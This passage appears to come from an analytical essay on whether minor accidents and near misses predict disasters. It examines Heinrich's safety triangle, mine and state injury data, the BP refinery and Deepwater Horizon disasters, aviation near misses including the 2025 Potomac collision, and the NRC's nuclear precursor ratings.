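In the late 1960s, Frank Bird, who also worked in insurance, did a far larger count using about 1.7 million accident reports from almost 300 companies. For each serious injury, he found 10 minor injuries, 30 cases of property damage and 600 near misses. The near-miss figure came from some 4,000 hours of interviews rather than the accident reports. Later counts found still other ratios.

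| Count | Top tier | Lower tiers, per event in the top tier |
|---|---|---|
| Heinrich, 1931 | Injury reported to an insurer | 29 first-aid injuries, 300 accidents without injury |
| Bird, late 1960s | Serious injury | 10 minor injuries, 30 cases of property damage, 600 near misses |
| British workplaces, mid-1990s | Death | 207 major injuries, 1,402 injuries costing at least three days' work, 2,754 minor injuries |
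| Confined spaces, 1991 | Serious injury or death | 1.2 minor injuries |

The confined-space figure makes sense because someone who climbs into a tank with too little oxygen is likely either to get out unharmed or to die.

Nobody can check Heinrich's count, because his files have disappeared. Dan Petersen, who co-wrote a posthumous fifth edition of the book, told Manuele that he had worked entirely from the earlier editions. Those editions describe the data differently. The claim that all 330 accidents had the same cause appears only in the first. In the second edition the accidents became "similar", and in the third they were also "of the same kind and involving the same person", with no sign of new data. The fourth edition, in 1959, was the first to give a sample size, "over 5,000 cases". If that covers all three tiers, only about 15 of the cases were major injuries, and Heinrich must have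 found records of more than 4,500 accidents that hurt nobody, at a time when companies rarely kept any. Manuele doubts that such a database existed.

Heinrich's defenders can partly answer this criticism by pointing out that he called the ratio an estimate and wrote for managers, not statisticians. Busch's *Book review* describes Heinrich's *Industrial Accident Prevention* as primarily a management book. Heinrich advised managers to investigate small accidents because there are many of them and they happen before serious ones. That advice could be sound even if the number 300 is worthless, but it depends on the common-cause hypothesis, which needs evidence of its own.

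### Why triangles are easy to find

Almost any severity distribution produces a triangle, because mild events usually outnumber serious ones. It can also produce Heinrich's exact ratio if the tiers are divided at the right points. For example, if severity follows an exponential distribution with a mean of 1, and accidents above 2.4 count as injuries and those above 5.8 as major injuries, 330 accidents will split on average into 300 without injury, 29 with minor injuries and 1 with a major injury. A Pareto distribution with an alpha of 1 gives the same split if the thresholds are 11 and 330.

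But above the top line, the first has a thin tail and the second has a fat one. A company could therefore confirm Heinrich's ratio without learning anything about how fat its tail is.

Reporting rules can also change the shape of a triangle. Between 2000 and 2012, American mines reported about 1,600 permanently disabling injuries, nearly 100,000 other injuries that led to lost working time, 48,000 lesser injuries and 22,000 accidents without injury. Below permanent disability, the counts fall as severity falls, the reverse of the usual triangle. Minor mishaps are presumably at least as common as injuries that keep miners off work, but mines have to report an accident without injury only if it appears on a list of dangerous events.

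### Comparing places and years

If minor and fatal accidents share causes, places with fewer minor accidents should have fewer deaths. Several studies have found the reverse.

Saloniemi and Oksanen (1998), in *Accidents and Fatal Accidents*, compared fatal and non-fatal accident rates in Finnish construction and manufacturing from 1977 to 1991. The two rates tended to move in opposite directions, and the relationship was statistically significant in construction. Dekker and Pitzer (2015), in *Examining the asymptote in safety progress*, give the correlation as −0.82 and interpret it to mean that construction sites with fewer reported incidents had more deaths. They also cite a similar pattern among airlines. But the Finnish study tracked whole industries, not individual sites. It also found that the death rate in construction rose when building activity fell, and a slump could change what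 was being built, who kept their jobs and how willing workers were to report injuries. Saloniemi and Oksanen took their results as support for the view that fatal and non-fatal accidents have separate causes, but warned that statistics on non-fatal accidents partly reflect how people report them.

American states show the same reversal. *States with low non‐fatal injury rates have high fatality rates and vice‐versa* (Mendeloff and Burns, 2013) compared death rates in construction with rates of injuries that led to time off, restricted work or a job transfer. The correlations were between −0.30 and −0.70 for 2003–2005 and 2006–2008. *Measuring Workplace Risks across States* (Mendeloff and Gray, 2020) extended the comparison to 1996–2014 for 24 states and found a correlation of −0.37. Georgia's reported injury rate was half of Wisconsin's, but its death rate was 2.5 times as high. With only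 24 states, chance alone would produce a correlation that strong about 7% of the time, so we can be more confident that the correlation is negative than about its size.

Mendeloff and Gray argue that if deaths and injuries merely had different causes, the correlation would be near zero, not negative. They had also already removed deaths from road crashes, public transport and violence, which make up 25% to 30% of construction deaths but only about 5% of the injuries. The mix of work doesn't seem to explain the result either, since the correlation was even more negative among specialist contractors alone.

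Their preferred explanation is that some employers both discourage reporting and neglect safety. Compensation rules may also contribute. Reported injury rates are 30% to 40% lower in states where injured workers wait seven days for benefits than in states where they wait three. A worker with a strained back has little reason to report it if benefits don't cover the first week, but a death is hard to hide. Mendeloff likewise concluded in RAND's *States with Low Workplace Nonfatal Injury Rates Have High Fatality Rates* (2012) that states with few reported injuries and many deaths were probably under-reporting injuries.

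This weakens the negative correlations as evidence about causes. They show that a count of reported minor injuries can be a bad measure of safety, and can even be higher where work is safer, but true injury rates might still rise and fall with deaths. Judging safety by reported injuries has distorted policy debate. In 1999, when the federal government proposed requiring every firm to have a safety programme, opponents objected that California, Washington and Oregon already required such programmes and had above-average injury rates, but all three states had death rates well below average.

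When Mendeloff and Burns compared fatal falls from heights with non-fatal falls from heights, the negative correlation was much weaker, though it did not become positive. Mixing different hazards may have caused part of the original mismatch. The correlation may also have weakened because a fall from a roof is harder to leave unreported than a sore back.

### Following the same mines

Following individual workplaces over time is a better test than comparing states, and the largest such study partly supports Heinrich. In *Examining Factors that Influence the Existence of Heinrich’s Safety Triangle*, Yorio and Moore (2018) tracked 27,446 American mines from 2000 to 2012 and tested whether a mine's accidents in one year predicted a death there in the next.

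Yorio and Moore found that mines with more injuries in one year were more likely to have a death the next, but much of this was because mines with more workers have more accidents of every kind. Each additional permanently disabling injury multiplied the odds of a death the following year by 6.6. When they adjusted for hours worked and other types of accident, this figure fell to 1.37, and the effect of less serious injuries almost disappeared.

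Time lost to injuries, which partly reflects how serious they were, was a better predictor of deaths. Mines that lost more than 100 working days in a year had 2.7 times the odds of a death the next year, compared with mines of similar size that lost none. Mines that lost 16 days or fewer had no higher odds than those that lost none, so the study found no sign that a few minor injuries warn of deaths.

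Mines must report some accidents even when nobody is injured, including roof falls, floods, fires, explosions of gas or dust, and failures of hoisting equipment. Unlike a sprained wrist, a roof fall that misses everyone is a near miss for a death. Per hour worked, mines that were about to have a death had reported accidents that injured nobody at nearly seven times the rate of other mines, but injuries that led to lost working time at only about twice the rate.

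Differences between types of mine probably explain some of that sevenfold gap. Nearly half the mines in the study were sand and gravel operations, which seldom have a roof that could fall. When Yorio and Moore put all the accident types and hours worked into one model, each extra event without injury was associated with only 2% higher odds of a death. They did not adjust for the type of mine in that model either.

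*Heinrich Revisited* (2020) also found, with significant caveats, that less severe incidents can predict deaths a year later. It adds little independent support because it used the same federal mine databases as the earlier paper.

Evidence that minor injuries predict deaths also does not establish that the two have a common cause. A mine in unstable rock may have more bruises and more deaths, but better gloves would reduce only the bruises. In ISHN's *The safety triangle*, the National Institute for Occupational Safety and Health, the agency behind the mine research, lists possible common causes of minor injuries and deaths as a subject for future work.

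### When minor accidents fall

Manuele tests the common-cause hypothesis by looking at how American insurance claims for workplace injuries changed over time. The frequency of claims fell by 54.7% between 1991 and 2008, and small claims fell the most. From 1999 to 2003, the percentage fall in claims of $10,000 to $50,000 was about a third of the fall in claims below $2,000, and for claims above $50,000 it was about a fifth.

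So if small claims fell by 30%, the largest fell by about 6%, and assuming a fixed ratio between them would have overstated the improvement in serious injuries fivefold. Cost is an imperfect measure of severity, because more expensive treatment can push the same injury into a higher cost band. But the gap is wide, and it is consistent with other reports. In 2010, Martin Anderson and Michael Denkl found that deaths in the oil and gas industry had not declined for five to eight years, although minor accidents had fallen considerably.

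Taubitz, global safety director at General Motors in the late 1980s, gives one reason for this in Safety+Health's *Examining the foundation*. He recalls that the exposures that killed people at the company had nothing to do with the sprains and strains in its injury reports. Senior managers were hard to persuade of this because they believed that cutting minor injuries almost to zero would also eliminate deaths.

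Other studies have compared causes directly, with mixed results. Yorio and Moore cite the Finnish research as evidence of separate causes and a study by Wright and van der Schaaf as evidence of common ones. Wright and van der Schaaf classified the causes of British railway incidents into 21 types and found that only three of them differed significantly in frequency among near misses, cases of damage, and injuries or deaths. The incidents all came from one industry with a fairly narrow range of hazards.

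The answer also depends on how far back an investigator traces the causes. At British sites that handle large quantities of dangerous chemicals, analysts traced both ordinary injuries and dangerous occurrences, such as leaks, to poor risk assessment and operating procedures. For the dangerous occurrences, they also blamed maintenance procedures and plant design. A company with careless managers may well have more accidents of every kind, but marking the edges of the stairs doesn't prevent a tank from rupturing, even if the same manager neglected both.

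Dekker and Pitzer conclude that there is no empirical support, or at least "a very troubled empirical basis", for the idea that minor accidents and disasters have equivalent causes. Saying there is no support is too strong, given the railway study and the evidence from mines. Their weaker conclusion is fair for the version that companies usually apply, in which any reduction in any minor injury counts as progress against disaster.

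### Texas City and Deepwater Horizon

On 23 March 2005, workers at BP's refinery in Texas City were restarting a unit after maintenance. They overfilled a tower with flammable liquid, which flowed into a vent stack and into the open air. The vapour caught fire and exploded, killing 15 people and injuring about 180. The refinery had recorded its lowest injury rate ever in 2004.

That rate mostly measured slips, cuts and strains, so it gave almost no information about whether a tower might overflow. The US Chemical Safety Board, which investigated, found much better warnings. Between 1994 and 2004, the same vent system had been involved in eight serious incidents, and in six of them it released flammable vapour that could have exploded if it had met a spark. Three people had also died in other accidents at the refinery in 2004, which should have been reason enough to distrust the injury rate.

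Five years later, the drilling rig Deepwater Horizon was finishing BP's Macondo well in the Gulf of Mexico when gas surged up the well and exploded, killing 11 workers and causing an enormous oil spill. According to Dekker and Pitzer, the disaster followed six years supposedly free of incidents and injuries. Senior visitors from the companies were touring the rig that day. The sociologist Andrew Hopkins, whom Dekker and Pitzer quote, argues that the visitors missed two chances to avert the disaster. They could have asked about a pressure test that was giving trouble, or checked whether more fluid was coming out of the well than going in. Dekker and Pitzer consider this hindsight, since people who know the outcome easily overestimate how well they could have predicted it.

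The Deepwater Horizon disaster also followed a relevant near miss. In December 2009, on another rig owned by Transocean, gas entered the pipe above a North Sea well in much the same way, but the crew sealed the well in time. The presidential commission that investigated the 2010 disaster found that the lessons had not reached the Deepwater Horizon's crew.

Two notorious disasters show that a good injury record can conceal a growing danger, and how. We can't tell from them how often this happens, because nobody writes reports about refineries that have few injuries and don't explode. Dekker and Pitzer add that the good record may itself do harm. Years without reported incidents can make a disaster hard to imagine, and managers who reward low incident counts encourage people to keep bad news to themselves.

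### Personal safety and process safety

Engineers now distinguish between *personal safety*, which concerns hazards that mostly injure one worker at a time, such as ladders and sharp tools, and *process safety*, which concerns controlling dangerous materials and energy to prevent fires, explosions and toxic releases. The distinction predates the Texas City accident, but that accident made it standard. After a 1998 explosion at Esso's gas plant in Longford, Australia, killed two people, Hopkins criticised companies for judging major hazards by their injury rates. In 2007, a panel on Texas City led by the former US secretary of state James Baker reported that BP had mistaken improving injury rates for evidence that its processes were safe.

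The industry responded by changing what it counted. In 2010, the American Petroleum Institute published a standard with four tiers of process safety indicators. The first tier covers larger leaks of hazardous material, and the second covers smaller ones. The third covers events that tested a safety system, such as a unit exceeding its pressure limit, and the fourth covers management tasks, such as overdue inspections. These tiers also form a triangle, but they all concern the same kind of danger, so they exclude unrelated injuries such as a twisted ankle in the car park.

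Counting both kinds of hazard together can make the risk of death appear to fall when it is rising. Suppose a refinery has 500 slips and trips a year, of which one in 50,000 is fatal, and two leaks of flammable vapour a year, of which one in 100 explodes and kills 15 people. It should expect 0.31 deaths a year, nearly all from explosions, or about one for every 1,600 incidents. If a safety campaign halves the slips and trips while neglected maintenance doubles the leaks, the number of incidents falls from 502 to 254. Applying the old ratio of deaths to incidents would give 0.16 expected deaths a year, about half the original figure, when the true figure has nearly doubled to 0.6.

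A ratio for vapour leaks alone would have shown the change. Even Manuele, who wants the profession to abandon Heinrich's triangle, accepts that frequent accidents may predict severe ones when they involve a powerful source of energy, as with heavy vehicles or electrical contacts. Heinrich also narrowed his claim, without explanation, from 330 accidents with one cause to 330 accidents "of the same kind". The evidence best supports the narrower claim that an incident-to-catastrophe ratio is informative when the small and large events involve the same hazard and follow the same causal path, and misleading when it pools hazards whose frequencies can change separately.

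Even then, the ratio applies only with the safeguards in place when it was measured. If the refinery replaced its open vent with a flare, which burns off escaping vapour, towers might overflow just as often, but far fewer overflows would cause an explosion. If it instead parked contractors' trailers beside the vent, as Texas City did, the same number of overflows would endanger many more people.

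## What do aviation's near misses say about its crashes?

From 2018 to 2022, one passenger died for every 13.7 million who boarded a commercial flight. From 1968 to 1977, one died for every 350,000, so flying became about 39 times safer. The MIT News article *Study: Flying keeps getting safer* attributes these figures to Arnold Barnett, a statistician at MIT, and Jan Reig Torra. They sorted countries into three groups by safety record. In the two safer groups, which include the United States, China and the European Union, the risk was about one in 80 million. Those countries had seven fatal accidents in five years, and a single crash in China accounted for 123 of the 153 passenger deaths.

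Seven accidents are too few to tell whether an eighth is becoming more likely. Near misses are far more common, and airlines study them more closely than almost any other industry does, so aviation should be a good place to find out whether near misses warn of disasters. The death toll of any one crash is also limited, so the size of a disaster is less uncertain than in other fields.

### How the industry counts near misses

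Confidential reports are the oldest source. Since 1976, pilots, controllers and mechanics have been able to report dangerous events, including their own mistakes, to a system NASA runs for the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), the American regulator. NASA removes the names, and the FAA may not use the reports to punish anyone. Airlines and control towers run similar schemes. Controllers must also report certain events, such as two aircraft passing closer than the rules allow.

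Other sources don't depend on anyone's willingness to report. In flight-data monitoring, airlines download data from aircraft recorders after routine flights and search it for signs of trouble. The data include alerts from the collision-avoidance system, which locates nearby aircraft by querying their transponders. A *traffic advisory* warns the crew that another aircraft is close, and a *resolution advisory* tells them to climb or descend. The FAA can also search radar tracks for aircraft that came near each other.

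These methods can give very different counts of the same hazard. *Midair Collision over the Potomac River* (2026), by the National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), which investigates American air accidents, includes figures the NTSB collected on how often airliners and helicopters came close to each other near Ronald Reagan Washington National Airport.

| Source | Period | Close encounters per year |
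|---|---|---|
| Army near-miss reports | 2019–2025 | 0 |
| NASA's confidential reports | 1988–2024 | 0.9 |
| Controllers' confidential reports | 2011–2023 | 2.1 |
| Controllers' mandatory reports | 2013–2024 | 8.2 |
| Airline pilots' confidential reports | 2020–2024 | 18 |
| Resolution advisories on airliners | 2021–2024 | 20 |
| Traffic advisories on airliners | 2021–2024 | 1,300 |
| Radar: within one nautical mile and 400 feet of height | 2021–2024 | 4,700 |

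The periods differ, but not nearly enough to explain a range from zero to 4,700. An organisation with a low incident rate may be safe, or its pilots may not be filing reports.

### Barnett's test

If near misses and crashes had the same causes, airlines with more near misses should also have more deaths. Barnett and Alexander Wang tested this in the Flight Safety Foundation's *Passenger-mortality Risk Estimates Provide Perspectives About Airline Safety* (2000), using major American airlines from January 1990 to March 1996. For each airline, they calculated the chance that a passenger who picked a flight at random would die on it:

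$$Q = \frac{V}{N}$$

Here $N$ is the number of flights, and $V$ is the sum of the shares of passengers killed on each one. A crash that kills everyone aboard adds 1 to $V$, and a crash that kills a fifth of the passengers adds 0.2, regardless of how full the aircraft was.

They then compared $Q$ with each airline's rate of nonfatal events. In aviation, an "accident" involves death, serious injury or substantial damage, and an "incident" is less serious. The correlation with death risk was −0.10 for incidents, −0.21 for incidents and accidents together, −0.29 for accidents alone and −0.34 for serious accidents, which exclude turbulence injuries and mishaps at the gate.

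So airlines with more nonfatal events had, if anything, fewer deaths. Barnett (1997), in *World Aviation Safety Data*, an earlier presentation of the same figures, pointed out that removing minor events made the indicator worse. This is surprising, because if trivial events had been obscuring a real connection, removing them should have revealed it.

Changes over time don't support the connection either. Between the early 1970s and the mid-1980s, incidents and accidents per flight doubled on American domestic airlines, while the death risk fell by a factor of three. Assuming a fixed ratio of deaths to incidents would therefore have overestimated the later death risk by a factor of six. *Measure for measure* (Barnett, 2007) later found a correlation of −0.18 between accidents per departure and death risk across individual years from 1987 to 2006.

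### Why the correlations were negative

Fatal crashes are so rare that chance has a large effect on an airline's safety record. The airlines with national networks had only 15 fatal accidents between 1987 and 1996. USAir flew 19% of the flights and had 53% of the losses, as measured by $V$. Barnett and Wang calculated that if all the airlines had been equally safe, there would still have been an 11% chance of one of them having a share that large. USAir's death risk was about five times that of its rivals in this decade, but about a fifth of theirs in the previous one.

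Death rates are so erratic that even a perfect warning sign would correlate only weakly with them. Suppose ten airlines could expect an average of one fatal crash each, their true risks typically differed from the average by 40%, and their incident rates tracked those risks exactly. The correlation between incidents and actual crashes would still be only about 0.37, and with ten airlines it could easily come out 0.3 higher or lower. A result of −0.10 would then be unremarkable, though −0.34 would be surprising. The same problem appears in Barnett's later figures, where the yearly rate of fatal accidents had a correlation of only 0.41 with the death risk, even though the death risk is calculated partly from that rate.

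Reporting may also matter, as it did with injuries on American building sites. But it is a poor explanation for the −0.34, because serious accidents are much harder to hide than incidents.

Barnett's explanation is that a nonfatal accident can be a sign of safety. In 1983, an Air Canada Boeing 767 ran out of fuel at cruising altitude, and its pilots landed it on an abandoned airstrip in Manitoba without any deaths. The landing counts as an accident, just as a fatal crash would. An airline whose crews are better at rescuing damaged aircraft will have more nonfatal accidents and fewer fatal ones from the same number of emergencies. That would lower the correlation, most strongly for the serious accidents.

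Finally, the totals combine events with largely different causes, such as a flight attendant breaking an ankle in turbulence and a crew flying into a mountain.

Barnett and Wang concluded that nonfatal events don't help to measure an airline's current safety, although safety staff should learn what they can from each one. Their conclusion is fair advice for anyone comparing airlines by incident totals. But the correlations pool all kinds of near miss, so they can't show that every kind is uninformative.

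### The collision over the Potomac

On the evening of 29 January 2025, an American Airlines regional jet was about to land at Reagan National when it collided with an Army Black Hawk helicopter. All 67 people on the two aircraft died. It was the deadliest American aviation accident since November 2001.

The controller had asked the jet to use runway 33, which aircraft approach from across the Potomac. A helicopter route with a ceiling of 200 feet ran beneath that approach, along the river's east bank. A helicopter flying at the ceiling above the shoreline would pass about 75 feet below an airliner on the normal descent path, and the gap shrank if the helicopter drifted over the water. Controllers relied on helicopter pilots to see and avoid airliners. That night, the Black Hawk's instructor pilot twice told the controller that he had the jet in sight. The aircraft collided at 278 feet, and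 the helicopter's crew apparently did not see the collision coming.

Radar data showed that airliners and helicopters had often come close to each other before. The airport had 944,179 commercial takeoffs and landings between October 2021 and December 2024.

| Aircraft closer than | Encounters | Share of operations | Collisions per year if distances were random |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 nautical mile sideways and 400 feet vertically | 15,214 | 1 in 62 | 2.5 |
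| 600 feet sideways and 400 feet vertically | 210 | 1 in 4,500 | 0.35 |
| 1,500 feet sideways and 200 feet vertically | 85 | 1 in 11,100 | 0.11 |

The 210 and the 85 are subsets of the 15,214 close encounters, so about one in 179 was very close by the strictest measure. (The NTSB's report gives the 85 as 0.004% of operations, but 85 divided by the number of operations is 0.009%.) Many of these encounters were within the rules, since pilots may fly this close if they can see each other.

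### Would the numbers have justified a forecast?

The collision happened a month after the period ended, so an analyst at the end of 2024 would have had 85 very close encounters and no collisions. After $n$ trials without a disaster, a standard rule puts the upper limit on the chance of disaster per trial at $3/n$, with 95% confidence. That limit is 3.5% per encounter here, so at 26 very close encounters a year, the risk could have been anything from almost zero to nearly one collision a year.

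Geometry narrows the range. A regional jet and a Black Hawk will hit each other if their centres pass within roughly 65 feet sideways and 20 feet vertically. Suppose the distances in the 85 closest encounters were spread evenly, up to 1,500 feet sideways and 200 feet vertically. The chance of a collision in each encounter would be

$$\frac{65}{1500} \times \frac{20}{200} \approx 0.43\%$$

which implies 0.37 collisions over the 39 months, or one every nine years.

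The last column of the table applies the same method to the other two counts. Using all 15,214 encounters, it predicts eight collisions in 39 months, but there were none. The assumption of random distances fails for this count because pilots, controllers and the route's ceiling kept most of the aircraft well apart. The 210 encounters imply one collision every three years. The estimate from the 85 encounters is the most believable because it already reflects most of the usual separation in height. It could still be several times too high, since pilots who see each other steer away.

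One collision every nine years would still have been an alarming risk. The airport had about 290,000 commercial operations a year, so that rate is one collision in 2.6 million operations, or about 30 times the total risk of dying on a flight in the safer countries. Even if pilots had avoided nine out of ten of these collisions, this one hazard would have been about three times as dangerous as everything else about a normal flight.

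So the data could not have supported a forecast of a collision in 2025, or even within ten years, but they would have justified moving the route.

It would have been harder to know that Washington was the place to look. In the five years to February 2025, flights near the airport had 13.9 resolution advisories per 10,000, compared with a national average of 21.7, and the airport ranked 114th out of 257. But the collision-avoidance system doesn't issue resolution advisories to aircraft descending below 900 feet, because it would give too many false alarms near runways. The ranking therefore left out the part of the approach where the collision happened. Analysts had noticed some risk from helicopters near bridges farther from the runways, where the aircraft were high enough to get the alerts.

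### Why nobody acted

After the collision, Transportation Secretary Sean Duffy said, "The data was there. It wasn't effectively analyzed" (WTOP, *NTSB makes urgent recommendation to partially shut down helicopter route*, 2025). The NTSB's final report reached a similar conclusion, and NTSB chairwoman Jennifer Homendy gave the board's full analysis to Congress in *On The NTSB Final Report on the DCA Midair Collision*.

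Several organisations lacked the data they needed. The Army had no flight-data monitoring for its helicopters, and the brigade's pilots had filed no hazard reports in the year before the collision. So the Army didn't know that helicopters often flew too high. On the stretch of the route that included the crash site, 260 of 523 flights went above the ceiling at some point. The airline that operated the jet had no access to the radar counts. Helicopter operators often didn't know they had set off alerts in airliners, and one changed its procedures when it found out.

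The FAA had most of the data but made little use of it. An automated system picked out 874 risky encounters around the airport between June 2022 and May 2025 and sent them to FAA staff for review. The reviewers classified none of them as a near midair collision, although pilots and controllers reported several close calls in the same period. According to Homendy, the reviewers focused on whether anyone had broken a rule. The FAA also had no standard definition of how close was too close, which made it hard to compare airports or track trends.

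Some controllers recognised the danger. After a military helicopter and a regional jet nearly collided in the same area in 2013, a working group of controllers proposed moving or closing the route. The group again suggested moving it in later years, and members recalled getting no explanation of why the FAA didn't. When the group asked for "hotspots" to be marked on the helicopter chart, the FAA refused because the term applied to hazards on the ground. FAA rules required a yearly review of the route, but the NTSB found no evidence that anyone had done one.

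The NTSB's *Systemic Failures Led to Midair Collision Over Potomac River in Washington* (2026) criticises the FAA for failing to act on either its count of the near misses or the warning it had received from people who understood them.

Routine also made the danger less noticeable. Controllers spoke of having to "make it work" as traffic grew, and an Army instructor pilot admitted he sometimes reported having a distant aircraft in sight before he had seen it. The NTSB calls this *normalization of deviance*, a term the sociologist Diane Vaughan used in her study of the Challenger space shuttle disaster. People deviate slightly from a rule, nothing bad happens, and the deviation becomes normal practice.

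### When a near miss feels like a success

Experiments have produced a similar effect. *How Near-Misses Influence Decision Making Under Risk* (Dillon and Tinsley, 2008) argues that managers learn less from near misses than from failures because they count a near miss as a success and feel safer afterwards. In one experiment, the researchers gave two groups the same data about failures but told only one group about earlier near misses. That group made riskier choices.

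A near miss can make people more or less cautious, depending on how they interpret it. *How Near-Miss Events Amplify or Attenuate Risky Decision Making* (Tinsley, Dillon and Cronin, 2012) found that people who saw a near miss as a disaster that didn't happen underestimated the danger and took more risks, while those who saw it as a disaster that almost happened were more cautious.

It can be rational to feel somewhat safer after a near miss. If each of the 85 very close encounters at Washington had carried a 10% chance of collision, there would almost certainly have been a collision, so the absence of one was good evidence that the chance was lower. But if the chance had been 1%, there would still have been a 43% chance of no collisions, and the airport could have expected one about every four years. Such a record can rule out an extreme danger, but it is a mistake to assume that it also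 rules out a serious one.

Airlines learn from some near misses. *Airline Safety Improvement Through Experience with Near-Misses* (Madsen, Dillon and Tinsley, 2016) studied 64 American airlines from 1990 to 2007. The airlines became safer after their own accidents and after other airlines' accidents. They also became safer after near misses, but only if the near miss belonged to a recognised category that had already caused accidents, such as fires on board or ice on the wings. Brigham Young University's *Airlines aren't learning enough from near misses, research says* (2016) lists some near misses that airlines tended to ignore, including faulty cockpit displays, congested taxiways and incapacitated crew members.

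In March 2000, a Southwest Airlines flight came in steeply and too fast at Burbank, California, ran off the end of the runway, went through a metal fence and stopped near a petrol station. Pilots had made this kind of approach for years without trouble. According to Georgetown University's *U.S. Airlines Learning from Accident Close Calls, But They Can Try Harder*, investigators thought that the same landing on a longer runway would probably not have ended in an accident, so each earlier success had depended partly on the length of the runway.

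Selective learning might also help explain Barnett's negative correlations. If airlines fix the problems behind the near misses they recognise, their remaining crashes will tend to have other causes. An airline that reports and fixes many problems could then have a high incident rate and a low death rate. It is unclear how much of Barnett's result this explains.

The encounters over the Potomac should have been easy to learn from, because everyone in aviation knows that midair collisions kill people. But the reviewers didn't classify any of them as near midair collisions, the category that airlines and regulators take seriously.

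### Why one route could be more informative than a whole airline

A large change in one hazard can barely affect the total number of reports. Between February 2020 and October 2024, airline pilots filed 16,116 confidential reports about Reagan National, of which 85 described close calls with helicopters. (The 85 very close encounters on radar are a separate count that matches by coincidence.) If the close calls with helicopters had doubled, the total would have risen by about half a percent. The total for an airline that serves a hundred airports would have changed even less.

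The encounters at Washington were also precursors, because they completed most of a known path to disaster. The two aircraft had reached almost the same place and height, and whether they collided depended largely on whether a pilot looked in the right direction in time. In one model, when two aircraft approach each other at 120 knots in daylight, the chance that a pilot has spotted the other aircraft doesn't reach 85% until 12 seconds before impact. At Washington, the helicopter crew were wearing night-vision goggles, which narrow the field of view, and were looking for one set of lights among a city's lights. Nobody can make a comparable estimate from an airline's total of bird strikes, hard landings and turbulence injuries, because those events don't lead to the same disaster.

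Even when a count covers only one type of event, interpreting it requires some knowledge of what prevents the disaster. Georgetown University describes a month of surveillance at four airports, during which taxiing aircraft sometimes came within three seconds of a possible collision. This happened five times in 16,433 interactions at Memphis and 21 times in 253,360 at Atlanta, so the rate was nearly four times as high at Memphis. Madsen and colleagues ask whether a higher rate means that an airport is more dangerous or that its staff are better at handling aircraft close together. We can't tell from the counts alone. On the Potomac route, investigators could examine the safeguard directly, and they found that it was weak.

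Analysts counted the 15,214 and 85 encounters after the collision, when they already knew which airport and which kind of encounter to look for. The NTSB has asked the FAA to define close encounters objectively and publish a database of where they happen. People could then check whether the places with the most close encounters later have collisions, but midair collisions involving airliners are now so rare that a clear answer could take decades.

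## What do nuclear power's near misses say about its meltdowns?

Aviation regulators mostly count near misses, but the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) also weights near misses at nuclear plants by estimating the probability that each would have ended in a meltdown. Its estimates cover events as far back as 1969. One American power reactor has melted down since then, at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania in March 1979, so we can compare the estimates with what happened.

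The disaster in these estimates is *core damage*, in which the fuel overheats and begins to melt. A common threshold is 1% of the core. Core damage doesn't always harm the public, because the building around the reactor can hold in the radioactive material. In *Generic and adaptive probabilistic safety assessment models*, Ayoub, Kröger and Sornette (2022) use the rule of thumb that this containment fails one time in ten.

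In 1978, the year before the Three Mile Island accident, a committee reviewing an early study of reactor risk recommended that regulators analyse precursors as they appeared. The NRC set up its Accident Sequence Precursor programme after the accident. *Precursors to Potential Severe Core Damage Accidents* (Minarick and Kukielka, 1982) reported the first results, for 1969 to 1979. According to the National Academy of Engineering's *Accident Precursor Analysis and Management* (2004), the programme focused primarily on the combined risk from all American plants rather than the risk from any one of them.

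### How the regulator rates a near miss

A nuclear plant has several safeguards against most failures, so a meltdown usually takes a series of things going wrong. Engineers draw the possible series as an *event tree*, which starts with an event such as the loss of electricity from the grid and branches at each safeguard, depending on whether the safeguard works. One branch might depend on whether the emergency diesel generators start and, if they don't, the next on whether someone restores power in time. Every path ends with the core either cooled or damaged. Engineers use a second set of diagrams, *fault trees*, to break each safeguard into its parts and estimate how often it fails. *Analysis of precursor accidents in nuclear power* (Wheatley, Kröger and colleagues, 2018) describes a model of the Leibstadt plant in Switzerland that has 309 event trees and more than 21,000 basic events.

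To rate a real event, analysts mark whatever failed as failed, leave everything else in the model at its usual probability, and recalculate the chance of core damage. The result is the *conditional core damage probability*. Suppose a plant loses grid power and one of its two generators won't start. If the other generator has a 2% chance of failing, and operators then have a 10% chance of not restoring power in time, the conditional probability is 0.02 × 0.1, or 1 in 500. If both generators had been available, with independent chances of failing, it would have been 1 in 25,000.

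Real events differ about as much. In 1996, a storm cut off grid power to a reactor at Catawba in South Carolina, and one of the plant's emergency circuits had no power for nearly two and a half hours. The NRC rates that event at 2 in 1,000. In July 2024, a reactor at South Texas also lost grid power, but its backups worked, and the NRC rated that event at 4 in a million. The first rating is 500 times the second, but a simple count would treat the two events as equal.

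Sometimes equipment is broken but nothing happens that requires it. Analysts then estimate how much the fault raised the chance of core damage while it lasted. In 2024, for example, a diesel generator at the Susquehanna plant in Pennsylvania was out of order for 96 days. American reactors lose grid power about 0.031 times a year, in the data that Ayoub and colleagues use, so the chance of losing it during those 96 days was about 0.8%. If the broken generator raised the chance of core damage in a grid failure by 1 in 1,000 (an invented figure), the added risk was about 8 in a million. The NRC estimated the actual added risk at between 1 and 10 in a million.

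The NRC's *Accident Sequence Precursor Program Summary Description* (2024) defines a precursor as an event with at least a one-in-a-million probability of leading to core damage. The threshold is one in 10,000 for an "important" precursor and one in 1,000 for a "significant" one. At some plants, the lowest threshold is higher for events in which the reactor shuts down, so uncomplicated shutdowns don't count as precursors.

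Few reported events qualify as precursors. American plants issued 165 event reports in 2024, according to the NRC's *Accident Sequence Precursor Program 2024 Annual Report* (2025). Screeners discarded 141 of them, and analysts identified nine precursors among the other 24. An inspection found a tenth at the Waterford plant in Louisiana, which had not reported the fault. Two of the ten are the same broken generator at Susquehanna, counted once for each of the plant's two reactors.

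### Adding up the probabilities

With a probability for each event, the NRC's near misses can do something that a bare count can't, which is to predict a number of meltdowns. Suppose there are $N$ conditions that could lead to core damage, such as a fire among the control cables or a valve that won't close. Then

$$\text{expected core damage events} = \sum_{i=1}^{N} P(C_i) \times \text{CCDP}_i \approx \sum_{i \in S} \text{CCDP}_i$$

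Here $P(C_i)$ is the chance that condition $i$ occurs, $\text{CCDP}_i$ is its conditional core damage probability, and $S$ is the set of conditions that occurred. Nobody knows the chance of every condition, so the approximation sets $P(C_i)$ to 1 for conditions that occurred and 0 for those that didn't.

This is right on average but can be far off in any one period. Suppose a certain fire has a 10% chance of happening in a decade and a 40% chance of causing a meltdown if it does. Its true contribution is 0.04 meltdowns per decade, but the sum includes 0.4 for it in the one decade in ten when it happens and nothing in the other nine.

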